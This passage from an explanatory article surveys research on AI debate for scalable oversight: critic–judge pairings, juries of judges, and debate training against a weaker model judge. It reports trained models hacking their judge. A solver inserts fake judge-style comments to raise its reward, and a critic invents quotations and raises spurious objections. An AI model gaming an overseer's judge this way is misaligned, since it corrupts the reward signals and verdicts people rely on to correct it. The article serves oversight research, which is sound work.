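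One message from the critic was enough to produce these results. Without the later rounds of rebuttal, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The procedure would therefore require fairly little work from an overseer.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that the successful pairings also had the most capable models. But an overseer can test both conditions in advance. The bank could give the critic and the judge the same set of software changes, some with planted flaws, and see whether the critic finds more of the flaws than the judge does. It could then read a sample of the judge's explanations to see whether the judge ran its own checks.

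### Several judges instead of one

Voudouris's proposal to use juries depends on judges making different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested it by combining the verdicts of small groups of people. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before debates and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident voters raised accuracy after debates to 65.3%, or about 1.9 right verdicts for every wrong one. If three people who were each right 61.3% of the time made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right 67% of the time, so voting did about as well as one could hope.

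In another condition, people judged a debate alone, talked it over with a coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes, and judged it again. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterwards.

Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than smaller ones. The researchers instructed some judges on each panel to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority switched to the majority's view more often when they were right (16.5%) than when they were wrong (8.6%), so a switch was evidence that the judge had been right before switching.

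Panels that mixed models from different companies did better. Dissenters gave way 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of varying the models from that of varying the backgrounds. Forcing a panel of identical judges to agree was the worst arrangement, lowering accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

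### Training against a judge

In all the experiments so far, the debaters stayed the same between debates. The original proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts, which lets them learn what the judge gets wrong. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI models not specially prepared to judge maths are easy to exploit in this way. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so an overseer looking for strange messages or obvious tricks would have missed them.

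Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether adding a critic makes judges harder to exploit. They trained one Gemini model in two roles. As Alice, it solved competition-style maths problems, and as Bob, it criticised Alice's solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which didn't change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

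When Alice trained without Bob, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. Alice had learned to add comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge also became less thorough, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% in a run that trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on true answers, an improvement of only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

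This worked only when Bob's criticisms had a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote much longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, so the results gave the overseer little information. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved the problem, but they leave little room to explain a subtle mistake.

Bob's behaviour also shows how a debater that can choose its side may come to argue as if it had been assigned one. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded. At the start, the fact that Bob objected was informative because it didn't object to everything. By the end, an overseer would have had to examine the content of the objection.

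Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but they helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by not letting it reason before it answered. With this weaker judge, Bob made up quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. The judge's verdicts were more accurate when Alice could reply, even though Alice used capital letters and made accusations of its own.

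A critic that can identify the right solution may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or its verdicts too hard to change.

Another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, had a less reassuring result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the set-up was similar, with a critic and a weaker AI judge on maths problems. Solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Accuracy can improve even when the judge is being exploited, because training can use a gap in win rates that is too small to make a single verdict informative.

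Kenton and colleagues point out that the two set-ups also differed. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long the model could reason. Kenton and colleagues don't claim to have solved judge hacking, which they expect to be the usual outcome unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

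### Letting the advocates agree

A debater who realises that the other side is right has to keep arguing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested removing that requirement on 620 expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. In one condition, the models debated. In the other, they looked for the point that led them to different answers, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave a final answer.

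| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Working together | 62.1% |

One of the two models was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have done as well as debate. Having the models work together did much better, but the judge contributed little. The models agreed on at least 96% of questions in every set, and in the cases the researchers examined, the judge accepted nearly all of these joint answers. If the judge had known which model in each pair was stronger, it would have done slightly better by always taking that model's answer, which was right 64.6% of the time.

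Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes both models are honestly looking for the answer. It suits a user who wants two chatbots to resolve a disagreement. An overseer who suspects that a system has its own goals can't rely on it, because the judge would accept a false answer just as readily as a true one if the two models agreed on it.

### One verdict or thousands

A person who asks two chatbots to argue about the congestion charge is in roughly the same position as Carro and Rahman's participants. These studies suggest that reading both sides improves people's answers modestly and protects correct beliefs better than reading one side. But like the persuasion experiments, they probably understate how much a user can learn from a single chatbot that chooses its own answer.

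The same error rate can be less or more serious for an overseer than for a user. A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time is of little use to someone with one question. But if 101 such judges made independent errors, a majority of them would be right about 94% of the time, and training can average over far more verdicts. Averaging doesn't remove errors that judges share, however, and training steers a system towards causing those errors because they reliably earn rewards. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study defended fixed statements and never learned from the verdicts, so, as the researchers point out, the results describe average cases and not the worst ones.

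The training experiments are therefore a better guide for overseers, but they used maths problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to struggle more with value judgements and other subjective questions, where persuasive or flattering arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones. An overseer training a system on such questions could include some with known answers and stop training when the judge starts getting those wrong. This would detect a general decline in the judge's accuracy, but not an exploit that works only on questions nobody can check.
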